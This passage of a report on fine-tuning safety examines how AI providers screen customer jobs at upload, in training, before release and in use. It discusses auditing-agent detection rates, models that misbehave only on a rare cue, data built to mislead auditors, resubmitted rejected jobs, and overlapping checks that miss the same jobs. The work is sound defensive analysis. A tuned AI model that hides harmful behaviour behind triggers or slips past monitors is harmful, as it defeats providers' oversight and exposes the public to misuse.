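|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
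| Data, questions and summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions, adapted test and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of the above except the standard test, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the data was far more useful than questioning the models without it. An agent that could only ask questions caught almost nothing at a 1% false-alarm rate, as one would expect if the harm appears only with the right prompt. When the agent could already read the data and ask questions, adding the standard test raised detection by about 15 percentage points, the summaries by 23 and the adapted test by 27. The summaries let the agent find the job in which only 1% of the records were harmful.

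The rise in detection from 4.2% to 56.2% in the last two rows is very unlikely to be a real effect of Python. With 100 harmless audits, a 1% false-alarm rate allows only one false alarm, so a few unusually high scores can raise the threshold enough to miss most of the harmful jobs. At a 5% rate, where a few odd scores matter less, Python added only 0.6 percentage points.

The researchers also calculated how often a randomly chosen audit of a harmful job would score higher than one of a harmless job, with ties counting as half. This measure, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 81.1% with every tool in the last row, 84.9% with the training data alone and 86.5% with data, questions and the adapted test. More tools raised the scores of harmful jobs, but also those of some harmless ones.

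Combining several audits also helped, especially when no false alarms were allowed. The researchers had the agent audit each job ten times with only the data and questions, then gave the ten reports to another agent, which could investigate further before choosing a final score. This caught 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools and 45.3% for the best single audit with more tools. At a 1% false-alarm rate, however, the combined version caught 50.7%, while a single audit with every tool caught 56.2%. An audit of that kind took several minutes and cost about $1, so the combined version would cost upwards of $10, still less than a tenth of the study's average training cost of $120 per job.

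These results come from 2025 models and varied with the model used as the auditor. OpenAI's o3 caught the problem in 16.6% of audits of harmful jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 with the same tools. Qwen 2.5 72B seldom gave harmless jobs a high score, but it was poor at bringing out harmful behaviour. A newer auditor might do better, though it would still face customers who design their data to mislead it. The researchers failed to distract the agent themselves, but they expect that a more skilled person could.

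### When a false alarm is partly right

The researchers counted any alarm about the five harmless jobs as false, but some of those alarms had a basis. The Kashmiri model sometimes answered harmful requests it should have refused, though its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. Training on Alpaca can weaken refusals, and the agent sometimes detected this. Educational examples of insecure code could help someone who wanted working exploits.

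The protein model's high scores look more like an ordinary error. The model often got them because the agent mistook its training data for false medical information.

The study labels jobs as harmful or harmless according to what the data was for, while a provider has to decide whether a model is safe to serve. If the retailer's emails have weakened a model's refusals, the provider would want to know, even though the retailer did nothing wrong. Counting such alarms as errors makes the agent look less useful to providers than it is. But an alarm doesn't always mean that fine-tuning made the model less safe, because, as the researchers acknowledge, a persistent agent can get harmful answers out of almost any model. Putting the same questions to the base model helps, but the comparison isn't perfect.

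The 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. One false alarm in 100 independent audits would be consistent with a true rate of about 5%, and these audits weren't independent, because they covered five jobs 20 times each. Real customers' jobs also vary far more than five datasets can.

### Twenty harmful jobs among 10,000

Suppose a service runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 20 are harmful, and an auditing agent catches half of the harmful ones with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It raises 10 true alarms. It also raises about 100 false ones, because 1% of the 9,980 harmless jobs is 99.8. The share of alarms that are true is

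10 / (10 + 99.8) ≈ 9%.

Automatically blocking every flagged model would hurt ten innocent customers for each harmful job it stopped, and closing their accounts would be even worse.

The same result is useful to a review team. With the agent, reviewers would have to examine an average of 11 jobs to find a harmful one, instead of 500. If each review took two hours, reviewing all 110 alarms would take one person 220 hours, or five and a half working weeks. The audits would cost about $10,000 at $1 each, though the agent with every tool would cost more.

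The agent supplies evidence with its score, so the team wouldn't have to start each review from scratch. A reviewer could send the reported prompts to the original and tuned models again and see whether only the tuned one gives a harmful answer. If neither does, the provider can release the model. If the tuned model does, the reviewer has to look at the data to judge whether the customer intended this, which may conflict with promises about who can read customers' files. The provider could repair an honest retailer's model or suggest changes to the data, but it would close the account of someone who had clearly trained a model for fraud.

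The provider could also run the ten-audit version on the 110 flagged jobs before anyone reviewed them, for little more than $1,100. This would probably remove some false alarms, but not those raised because harmless data had weakened a model's refusals, since another audit would find the same weakness.

Reviewing the flagged jobs more carefully would not find the ten harmful jobs that the agent missed. Lowering the threshold would catch some of them. At the study's 5% false-alarm rate, detection was about 60%, so the service would find 12 harmful jobs instead of 10, but it would have to review about 499 false alarms instead of 100.

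A malicious customer could also resubmit a rejected job. If each audit independently had a 50% chance of catching it, at least one of three attempts would get through 87.5% of the time. The provider can reduce this risk by comparing new files with rejected ones and sending close matches straight to the review team.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as harmful. If ordinary training had damaged another 480 of the 10,000 models, and the provider wanted to catch those too, the same detection rates would give 250 true alarms and 95 false ones. But the agent would probably catch fewer than half of the accidentally damaged models, because the damage is often subtle. The researchers describe this as a remaining challenge.

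### Whether anyone tests the checkpoints

The pre-release test normally covers the final model, but OpenAI's customers can use any of a job's last three checkpoints. *Checkpoints*, part of OpenAI's technical reference, describes a checkpoint as "ready to use". According to OpenAI's guide, the company tests the safety of "the resulting model" after the job finishes. The guide doesn't state whether OpenAI also tests the earlier checkpoints, or whether it blocks them when the final model fails.

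Microsoft likewise lets customers deploy the three most recent checkpoints, copy them to other accounts, or use them as the starting point for another job. According to its documentation, if a customer pauses a job partway through, Microsoft makes that checkpoint deployable only after safety evaluations. Microsoft doesn't state whether it also evaluates the checkpoints of jobs that run to the end.

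An earlier checkpoint may well be safer than the final model, since stopping early sometimes limits the damage, but it could also be more dangerous. If overfitting makes the final model worse at answering any question, that model could pass a safety test because it is less capable, while a checkpoint from two epochs earlier gives harmful answers that work.

Testing all three versions would triple the cost, and most customers will use only one. The provider could instead test an earlier checkpoint when a customer asks to deploy it, and block its use until the test is complete. This is harder on Tinker because customers can sample from the model after any training step.

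## Monitoring the tuned model in use, and models that leave the provider

If a tuned model runs on the provider's machines, every prompt and answer passes through them, so the provider can keep checking the model after release. It can block a single answer, look for patterns across an account, ask the customer for an explanation, test the model again or stop serving it. The provider loses nearly all of these options once the customer downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

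### Filters that fine-tuning doesn't weaken

A provider can run a moderation classifier on each prompt before the model answers, and on each answer before the user sees it. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for customers using its Gemini models, describes such filters as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but leaves a separate filter as it was. If the retailer's model began answering requests for malware, its answers would still have to pass the same filter.

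Google's fixed filters block child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information, and customers can't turn them off. Its configurable filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. They score each answer for how likely it is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be, and the customer chooses the level at which Google blocks it.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, the configurable filters are off by default. Another part of the guide marks a medium threshold as the default, so a careful customer would choose a setting explicitly. Leaving the filters off may be reasonable for a model with intact safety training, but a customer who fine-tunes a model without changing the setting may weaken its refusals and have no filter to catch the harmful output.

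### From single flags to patterns

One flagged message is weak evidence of misuse. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless exchanges. If the retailer's support desk handles 10,000 exchanges a day, it would get about ten false flags daily. Three flags on an account that sent only 50 requests would be much more suspicious. If the classifier's errors were independent, 50 harmless requests would produce three or more flags only about once in 50,000 times.

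Microsoft considers how often harmful content appears in an account's traffic, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour seems intentional. Repeated jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to get around a model's refusals, raise an account's score. This sign may be missing when a model no longer refuses after tuning, because the user can ask for harmful content directly.

If Microsoft confirms enough abuse, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access. Microsoft may act sooner if the abuse is severe or recurs. AWS also asks customers for information, and suspends those who don't cooperate. In June 2026, AWS said it might share its classifiers' results with model developers, though not the prompts or answers. A developer could then learn that its model was being misused on another company's platform.

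OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks* describes a stricter timetable for GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI classifies requests by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to GPT-5.

A retailer's shoppers could trigger this process, so OpenAI lets its customers attach a code to each request that identifies the user without naming them. OpenAI can then delay that user's answers for extra checks, or block the user without blocking the whole organisation. As of June 2026, it might impose these restrictions for risky or suspicious biological or chemical activity. Blocking a shopper makes sense if they are misusing the model, but if fine-tuning has damaged the model, the block removes the person who exposed the fault and leaves the model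 in service.

### Whether these checks cover tuned models

The companies' documents differ in whether they expressly apply these checks to tuned models.

| Company and date | Checks during use | Express mention of tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, June 2026 | Classifiers on prompts and answers, and a search for recurring behaviour | Its classifiers "may" run on models tuned on Bedrock |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Risk classification of requests to GPT-5 and later models | None for this process; a separate line says safety checks cover "all fine-tuned models" |
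| Google Cloud, July 2026 | Fixed and configurable filters for Gemini text models | None in its account of how the filters work |
| Microsoft, May 2026 | Real-time filters, and a search for patterns of abuse | The filters cover models "base or fine-tuned" |
| Thinking Machines Lab, January 2026 | A right to monitor use, with no duty to do so | The right covers the whole service, which includes fine-tuning and hosting models |

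Microsoft makes the clearest commitment. Amazon said only that it "may" check tuned models, which doesn't require it to. AWS had rewritten that page by October, and the new version doesn't mention tuned models.

OpenAI's statement about "all fine-tuned models" links to its description of the pre-release test, so it is poor evidence of monitoring during use. The account process applies to GPT-5 and later models, while OpenAI's guide to supervised fine-tuning lists only models from the GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI may well monitor tuned GPT-4.1 models similarly, but a customer can't confirm that from these documents.

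### What real use reveals

Monitoring shows the provider which requests people send. This helps most with a model that misbehaves only in response to a rare cue, such as one order number in a million. A tester has to guess the cue, but anyone exploiting the model has to include it in a prompt. The provider then sees that prompt together with the harmful answer, and its classifier can flag the exchange without identifying the cue.

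The number of requests also matters. In announcing Microsoft's extended support for tuning two GPT-4o models, davevoutila wrote that hundreds of customers had pushed "trillions of tokens" through tuned versions. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, a trillion tokens would be a billion exchanges. If one answer in 100,000 were harmful, there would be 10,000 harmful answers. At that rate, a pre-release test with 300 prompts would have a 99.7% chance of producing no harmful answers.

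One developer described such a problem in the OpenAI forum thread *Usage policy violations with fine-tuned model*. They had screened every prompt in the training data with OpenAI's moderation tool, and they screened users' messages too, but the tuned model still occasionally produced discriminatory or violent language. The developer suspected that the tool had missed abusive material in the training data, though other causes are possible.

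How a customer uses a tuned model can also be evidence of intent. A harmful training record could be an accident, but someone who tunes a model on such records and then asks it for phishing emails every day is unlikely to have included them by accident. The provider can get this evidence only if it links the training job to the model's later traffic. Amazon and Microsoft describe looking for patterns in prompts and answers, but neither mentions comparing them with the training file.

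### The limits of monitoring

Monitoring often finds harm only after it has happened. A filter that runs before the user sees an answer can prevent the harm, but a search for patterns needs several incidents. A customer who wanted one set of instructions for making a weapon could get them before any pattern appeared. Under OpenAI's usual timetable, an organisation that ignored a warning could keep sending requests for a week, though OpenAI might reject some.

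A classifier may also be a poor fit for the customer's business. The crime-novel publisher whose training file might fail an upload check would also look abusive in use if the provider compared it with an average customer. Comparing the publisher with its own past use would work better, but a new customer has no usage history, and an account that has misused the service from the start would look normal.

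The same classifiers could miss insecure code or subtly wrong medical advice, so a tuned model that gave such answers might do harm for months without being flagged unusually often.

Honest customers may worry about being penalised for a fault they are trying to fix. The developer in the forum thread had begun screening the model's answers to keep abusive ones from users, but still feared that OpenAI would count those answers against the account. A provider could reduce this worry by asking, before it decides to suspend an account, whether the customer had blocked the answers.

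Customers can also watch for problems. Microsoft offers a dashboard that shows the number and share of requests its filters have blocked. A retailer could compare the share before and after switching to its tuned model. If shoppers were still sending the same kinds of messages, a sharp rise would suggest that fine-tuning had changed the model, although the dashboard can't show harm that the filters don't detect.

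The provider can review only what it has kept, and some customers' agreements prevent it from storing prompts or letting staff read them. In 2025, Google said it might log prompts if its classifiers detected suspicious activity that needed further investigation. Limiting logging to these cases protects ordinary customers' privacy, but if logging starts after the first suspicious prompts, reviewers may lack the earlier conversations they need to understand those prompts.

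### Testing again and withdrawing a model

After an alarm, the provider can run the flagged prompts on the base model, as in a review before release. If the base model gives the same harmful answers, withdrawing only the tuned model would achieve little. The provider could also retest every tuned model when it improves its pre-release test, since models that passed the old test may still be in use. In its statement that it checks all fine-tuned models, OpenAI doesn't say whether it repeats those checks.

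The provider can withdraw one model or suspend the whole account. If it withdraws only the model, an honest retailer can run its support desk on an untuned model while it repairs its data, but a fraudster can train another model. If Thinking Machines Lab suspends an account, it must make reasonable efforts to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. The customer still owes any fees it incurs during the suspension.

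A provider can remove tuned models by retiring their base model, but this is usually slow and removes safe models along with dangerous ones. OpenAI, for example, scheduled all tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026. On Microsoft's platform, tuned models can stay in service after their base model retires, so Microsoft can't rely on retirement to remove an unsafe one.

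### When the customer takes the weights away

Some customers download a model to keep their prompts on their own machines and to guard against unannounced changes. Thinking Machines lets customers download certain open models with their modifications. Its January 2026 terms exclude the company's own models unless it expressly agrees otherwise in writing. A separate policy covers Inkling, the company's own open-weight model.

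With an open-weight model, the customer needs only the adapter, because the base model is already public. The two together work as they did on the provider's machines, but without the provider's filter. If Thinking Machines later discovers that the model gives instructions for making explosives, it can delete its copy of the adapter and close the account, but the customer's copy will keep working.

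The provider can test the model only until the customer downloads it, and even a thorough test has limited value. The customer can train the model further on another machine, and the result may behave differently from the version that passed. The provider could keep a fingerprint of the tested file to recognise an unaltered copy later, but changing a single weight would change an ordinary fingerprint.

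Once a customer downloads a tuned model, the provider depends on other people to report misuse. Thinking Machines Lab gives an email address for reporting incidents in its policy for downloaded models but doesn't describe any technical way to monitor them. The policy also requires anyone who offers such a model to the public to disclose known material risks. Honest distributors would probably comply, but the requirement doesn't cover weaknesses they haven't found.

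### Whether a customer could simply train elsewhere

If a host rejects a job on an open-weight model, the customer can download the same model and train it without any checks. Critics could therefore argue that checks on these models inconvenience honest customers and barely slow malicious ones.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the share of customers who succeed elsewhere. If a host stops a share d of harmful jobs, and a share s of those customers manage to train the same model elsewhere, the host prevents

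d(1 − s)

of the harmful jobs. With d at 50% and s at 80%, it prevents 10%. If every rejected customer succeeded elsewhere, it would prevent none.

No one seems to have measured s, but it should be lower for large models. At two bytes per weight, a model with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 gigabytes, which fits on one good consumer GPU. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker had added Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. At the same precision, its weights would take up 2 terabytes, which would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and training would need more memory still.

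A host also supplies skills that many customers lack. *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, an article about Tinker's launch, says that the service schedules the work, allocates the machines and recovers if a GPU crashes, so the customer can work as though using a single device. *Tinker Is a Hosted Fine-Tuning Service for Open Source LLMs* notes that fine-tuning large models otherwise takes so much labour and computing that mostly well-funded research teams do it. SiliconANGLE reported that sharing one base model among LoRA customers also reduces the hardware needed.

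These advantages give a host some power to prevent harm if its competitors don't offer the same help without checks. Together AI and Baseten have services much like Tinker's, so a rejected customer may be able to use one of them instead of running its own machines. Someone who wants to write phishing emails may not need a trillion-parameter model, and for small models the critics are probably right about determined customers.

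Their argument doesn't apply to careless customers, who would probably remove bad records once a check flagged them rather than rent GPUs to train on them. The argument is also weaker for closed models such as GPT-4.1, since only the companies that hold the weights can train them. Open models may be good enough for some purposes, but they don't always match the best closed ones. Software developer Simon Willison quotes Thinking Machines' admission that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today".

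A host must also follow the law and its contracts with suppliers, even if customers could train elsewhere and its checks don't reduce total harm. If it serves the tuned model, any harmful answers come from its machines. But a host that rejects too many harmless files may drive honest customers to train on their own machines, where they might not test the model's safety.

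## Choosing the stage at which to screen

A provider can check a fine-tuning job when the customer uploads the data, while the model trains, before it lets anyone use the resulting model, or while people are using it. Each check takes resources, and most will stop some honest customers, so the provider must decide which ones to run and how much to rely on each.

| Stage | What the provider can observe | What it costs | Who bears a mistake | Can the provider still prevent harm? | What access it needs |
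|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | The records, but not the model they will produce | Little, since a classifier reads each record once | The customer loses the job or has to cut its data; later checks must catch what this one misses | Yes | Readable data |
| Training | How each batch would change the model | About 1.1 to 3.8 times the computing of ordinary training in published tests | The customer, whose model may learn less without the customer knowing | Yes, by limiting the damage | Control of the training loop and a set of safety examples |
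| Pre-release | The tuned model's answers to chosen prompts | A full training run, plus the test (about $1 for a single audit by an AI agent) | The customer loses time and perhaps the training fee; the public bears a missed fault | Yes, unless the customer has already used or downloaded a version | The tuned model, and ideally the base model and the data |
| In use | Real requests and answers, and patterns over time | Some computing for every exchange, plus staff to review flags | The customer's service may stop; anyone harmed before detection bears the delay | Partly: a filter can block an answer, but a pattern takes several incidents | Prompts and answers, so the model has to run on the provider's machines |

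Defences that run during training limit the damage, but they don't identify which jobs the provider should stop. The choice of where to screen is therefore mostly among the other three stages.

### Where to put the most effort

Checking data at upload takes little compute because the provider hasn't trained anything yet. It is also the only check that can keep known illegal images out of training. A provider that finds them later has already trained a model on them, so it needs to screen for illegal material at upload, whatever other checks it runs.

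Screening uploads is much weaker as a safety check, because a file can damage a model without containing anything a content filter would flag. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that 10 to 100 such records were enough to make a model answer a broad range of harmful requests. An upload check can also block jobs that would have produced acceptable models, such as Ayala's classifier for violent text.

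Testing the finished model avoids both problems, since the provider judges the model's answers and not its training data. One test can detect damage from harmful records, ordinary records or a high learning rate, and the provider doesn't need to know which was responsible. Choosing the prompts is difficult, because the test may omit the one phrase that makes a model misbehave. The provider also has to complete a training run before it can reject anything.

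The case for concentrating on how a model is used is that intentions and consequences become visible at that stage. If a retailer's model no longer refuses harmful requests but shoppers only ask about returns, nobody is harmed, and blocking the model would achieve little. Stanford HAI recommended that policymakers focus on overseeing downstream use, sharing information and reducing risk, and pay less attention to whether a model is open or closed.

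Monitoring works well against harms that build up through repetition, such as spam, because the provider can suspend the account after the first few incidents. It works poorly when a single answer could do serious damage, and the provider can't monitor a downloaded model.

Checking at every stage can catch more problems, because each stage reveals faults that the others hide. The training file may contain a phrase that triggers bad behaviour, tests of the finished model may show that training on ordinary emails has weakened its refusals, and the way the customer uses the model may show what they want it for. But each extra check also stops some honest jobs, even if it never finds a harmful one, and staff may be less careful if they expect a later check to catch their mistakes. Whether another check is worthwhile depends on how many harmful jobs it catches that the others miss.

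### Two checks on 10,000 jobs

Suppose a service receives 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are harmful. An upload check catches 60% of the harmful jobs and wrongly rejects 2% of the honest ones. A test of the finished model then catches 50% of the remaining harmful jobs and wrongly blocks 1% of the remaining honest ones. All these rates are illustrative.

| | Harmful jobs | Honest jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 20 | 9,980 |
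| Stopped by the upload check | 12 | 199.6 |
| Stopped by the model test | 4 | 97.8 |
| Released | 4 | 9,682.6 |

The two checks let four harmful jobs through and stop about 297 harmless ones. That is 3% of harmless jobs, or nearly 19 for each harmful job stopped.

The upload check saves only $1,440 in training by rejecting 12 harmful jobs early, based on the average of $120 per job in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. It also rejects about 200 harmless jobs, which represent about $24,000 of training that customers wanted.

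Reviewing flagged files before rejecting them would help honest customers considerably. The upload check flags about 212 files, which would take 53 hours to review at 15 minutes each. If reviewers cleared nine in ten of the honest files and mistakenly cleared one of the 12 harmful ones, the two checks would stop about 120 honest jobs instead of 297 and let through an average of 4.5 harmful jobs instead of four. Many providers would accept that trade-off if their contracts let staff read customers' files.

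### When two checks miss the same jobs

In the example, the model test catches half of the harmful jobs that the upload check missed. A test that catches half of all harmful jobs may catch a much smaller share of those, because a job that is hard to spot in the uploaded file may also be hard to spot in the finished model.

Suppose the test alone would catch an average of 10 of the 20 harmful jobs. It might catch 70% of the 12 that the upload check catches, but only 20% of the eight that the upload check misses. It would still catch an average of 10 (8.4 + 1.6), but an average of 6.4 harmful jobs would get through both checks instead of four.

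In general, the number that get through is

N × m₁ × m₂,

where N is the number of harmful jobs, m₁ is the share the first check misses, and m₂ is the share of those missed jobs that the second check also misses. Here, 20 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 4, while 20 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 6.4. A test that catches 10 of the 20 jobs overall could leave as few as none, if it catches all eight that the upload check missed, or as many as eight, if it catches none of them.

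Adding checks helps little if they keep missing the same jobs. Suppose the provider adds two more model tests, for a total of one upload check and three model tests. Each test catches 20% of the harmful jobs that reach it and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones. About 4.1 harmful jobs still get through, slightly more than with the two checks in the original example, and the provider blocks about 490 honest jobs instead of 297.

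Two checks that look for the same signs are likely to miss the same jobs. Microsoft's upload check and model test use the same harm categories, which don't include malware, so a model trained to write malware could pass both. If the provider applied those categories to the deployed model's answers, this third check would have the same weakness. A tool that scans code for security holes might catch only a few harmful jobs overall, but they would be jobs the other checks miss.

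The provider can also use one check to improve another, as the auditing agent did when it based its test prompts on the training data.

A provider can't measure the overlap from its ordinary jobs, because it doesn't know which harmful jobs it missed. It would have to create harmful jobs, run them through the upload check, train models on those that passed and see how many the model test caught. With eight such models, a test that catches half in the long run would catch two or fewer about 14% of the time. With 100 models, the estimate would usually be accurate to within ten percentage points, and the training would cost $12,000 at $120 per job.

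The auditing study comes close to this kind of measurement, because its harmful jobs had largely got past content moderation. Its detection rate of about half is therefore a better estimate for harmful jobs that an upload check misses than for all harmful jobs. But the researchers chose only eight harmful jobs, which can't represent everything customers might upload.

### What official guidance asks for

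NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, aimed mainly at companies that develop large models. The consultation closed on 15 March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, which listed no final version as of December 2025.

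NIST's advice on fine-tuning starts before any customer uploads a file. It suggests that developers consider when to allow fine-tuning through an API, because customers could train a model on dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often. It also suggests training models so that their safeguards are harder to remove later, as methods such as Vaccine and Booster aim to do.

NIST recommends that developers consider safeguards before, during and after training, as well as in the products that use the model. They should have evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety in case they have underestimated the risk, with a larger margin for severe or uncertain risks. A provider has good reason to leave this margin if it doesn't know how much its checks overlap.

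Once a model is in use, NIST suggests using cheap automated detection followed by human review, and periodically testing whether the detection works. It also recommends that developers ask the companies that distribute their models to monitor for misuse and share information about that monitoring. On a hosted service, this could help a developer that has the right to act against a customer but can't see what the customer is doing.

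The draft covers only deliberate misuse that threatens public safety or national security, and explicitly excludes accidental harm. It therefore offers little direct guidance on a case like a retailer that fine-tunes a model on its emails and unintentionally weakens the model's refusals.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can use to comply with the AI Act. It applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter may indicate the norms that will shape what is expected of leading developers worldwide.

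Companies that sign the code commit to safety measures that are robust enough against pressure such as "fine-tuning attacks", and to testing them under such pressure. A developer could test them by fine-tuning its own model and seeing how easily the refusals disappear. The result would be useful for every later job on that model, but it wouldn't show whether a particular customer's job was harmful.

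Signatories also commit to monitoring their models after release. They must reassess a model if further training, among other changes, materially undermines their reasons for considering its risks acceptable. If a company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the assessment before releasing the changed model. One retailer's fine-tuning job would be very unlikely to require a reassessment, but opening a fine-tuning service on a very capable model might, because it would let many customers weaken the same refusals.

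Both documents list filtering training data as an example of a safeguard, but neither says that this includes customers' fine-tuning files or describes a specific check on customers' uploads.

Both do mention restricting access to some users. In its appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST suggests basic identity checks and monitoring for capabilities that have many legitimate uses and some potential for misuse. For capabilities that could do more serious harm, it suggests also verifying that the user belongs to an institution. A fine-tuning provider could apply similar rules to decide who may train its most capable models. An identity check uses different evidence from a file scan or model test, so it may catch malicious customers whom those checks miss, but it would not prevent accidental damage by honest customers.

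The two documents also include fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing. The results can help a provider decide how strict its checks need to be. If a developer trains away a model's refusals and finds that it still can't give useful help with a biological weapon, an ordinary customer's job is unlikely to produce a model that can. If the model can help, relying on monitoring would be reckless, because a single missed job could do enormous harm.

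### Which checks to run on three kinds of service

A developer that serves its own closed model can run every check because it has the customer's file, the weights and its own safety data. It can also withdraw a model it shouldn't have released. OpenAI is one example, although it is phasing out its fine-tuning service.

The developer should first compare the file with known illegal material and reject any match. It can then scan the records for other harmful content, but should treat most flags as a reason for human review or more thorough testing of the finished model. During training, the developer can cap the learning rate. Huang and colleagues chose a low rate for their experiments because it limited the rise in harmful answers while still letting the model learn to classify film reviews.

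The developer should make its main screening decision after training, when it can test both the tuned model and the base model with prompts based on the customer's data. It should also test any earlier checkpoint before the customer can use that checkpoint. Once a model is in use, filters and monitoring can catch some of what the tests missed, as far as the customer's privacy terms allow.

A host that serves another company's model, as Amazon does with Qwen, can run most of these checks but knows less about the base model than its developer does. It should test each base model before accepting jobs so it can later tell which faults a customer's training introduced. NIST recommends that companies adapting another developer's model start from that developer's risk information, which is possible only if the developer shares it.

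The host can check the upload, test the tuned model and monitor its use, in that order. Defences during training are a lower priority, because the host may lack the safety data these defences need. The host should also agree in advance on how it will report misuse to the developer.

On a service like Tinker, where customers write their own training loops and can download the results, the provider may never receive a complete training file. It can scan batches as they arrive and keep a running count of harmful records for each account, to catch those spread thinly across many batches. It can also scan the text a model generates during training, but this is weaker evidence of misuse, because in reinforcement learning a customer may need the model to produce bad answers so that the training can penalise them. Blocking those answers automatically could ruin a legitimate job, so the provider would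 do better to flag them for later review.

A full safety test matters most before a download, because the provider can't recall a copy afterwards. NIST gives a similar reason for offering a new model through an API before releasing its weights. Thinking Machines could require a checkpoint to pass this test before a customer may download it. It would then need to run the full test only on checkpoints customers wanted to download. Customers could still use untested checkpoints on the service, so Thinking Machines would also need to monitor that use and run a quick test when a customer began sending a checkpoint regular traffic.

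Because customers can train small open models elsewhere more easily than large ones, a provider with a limited budget could run the most thorough tests on its largest models and shorter tests on the small ones.
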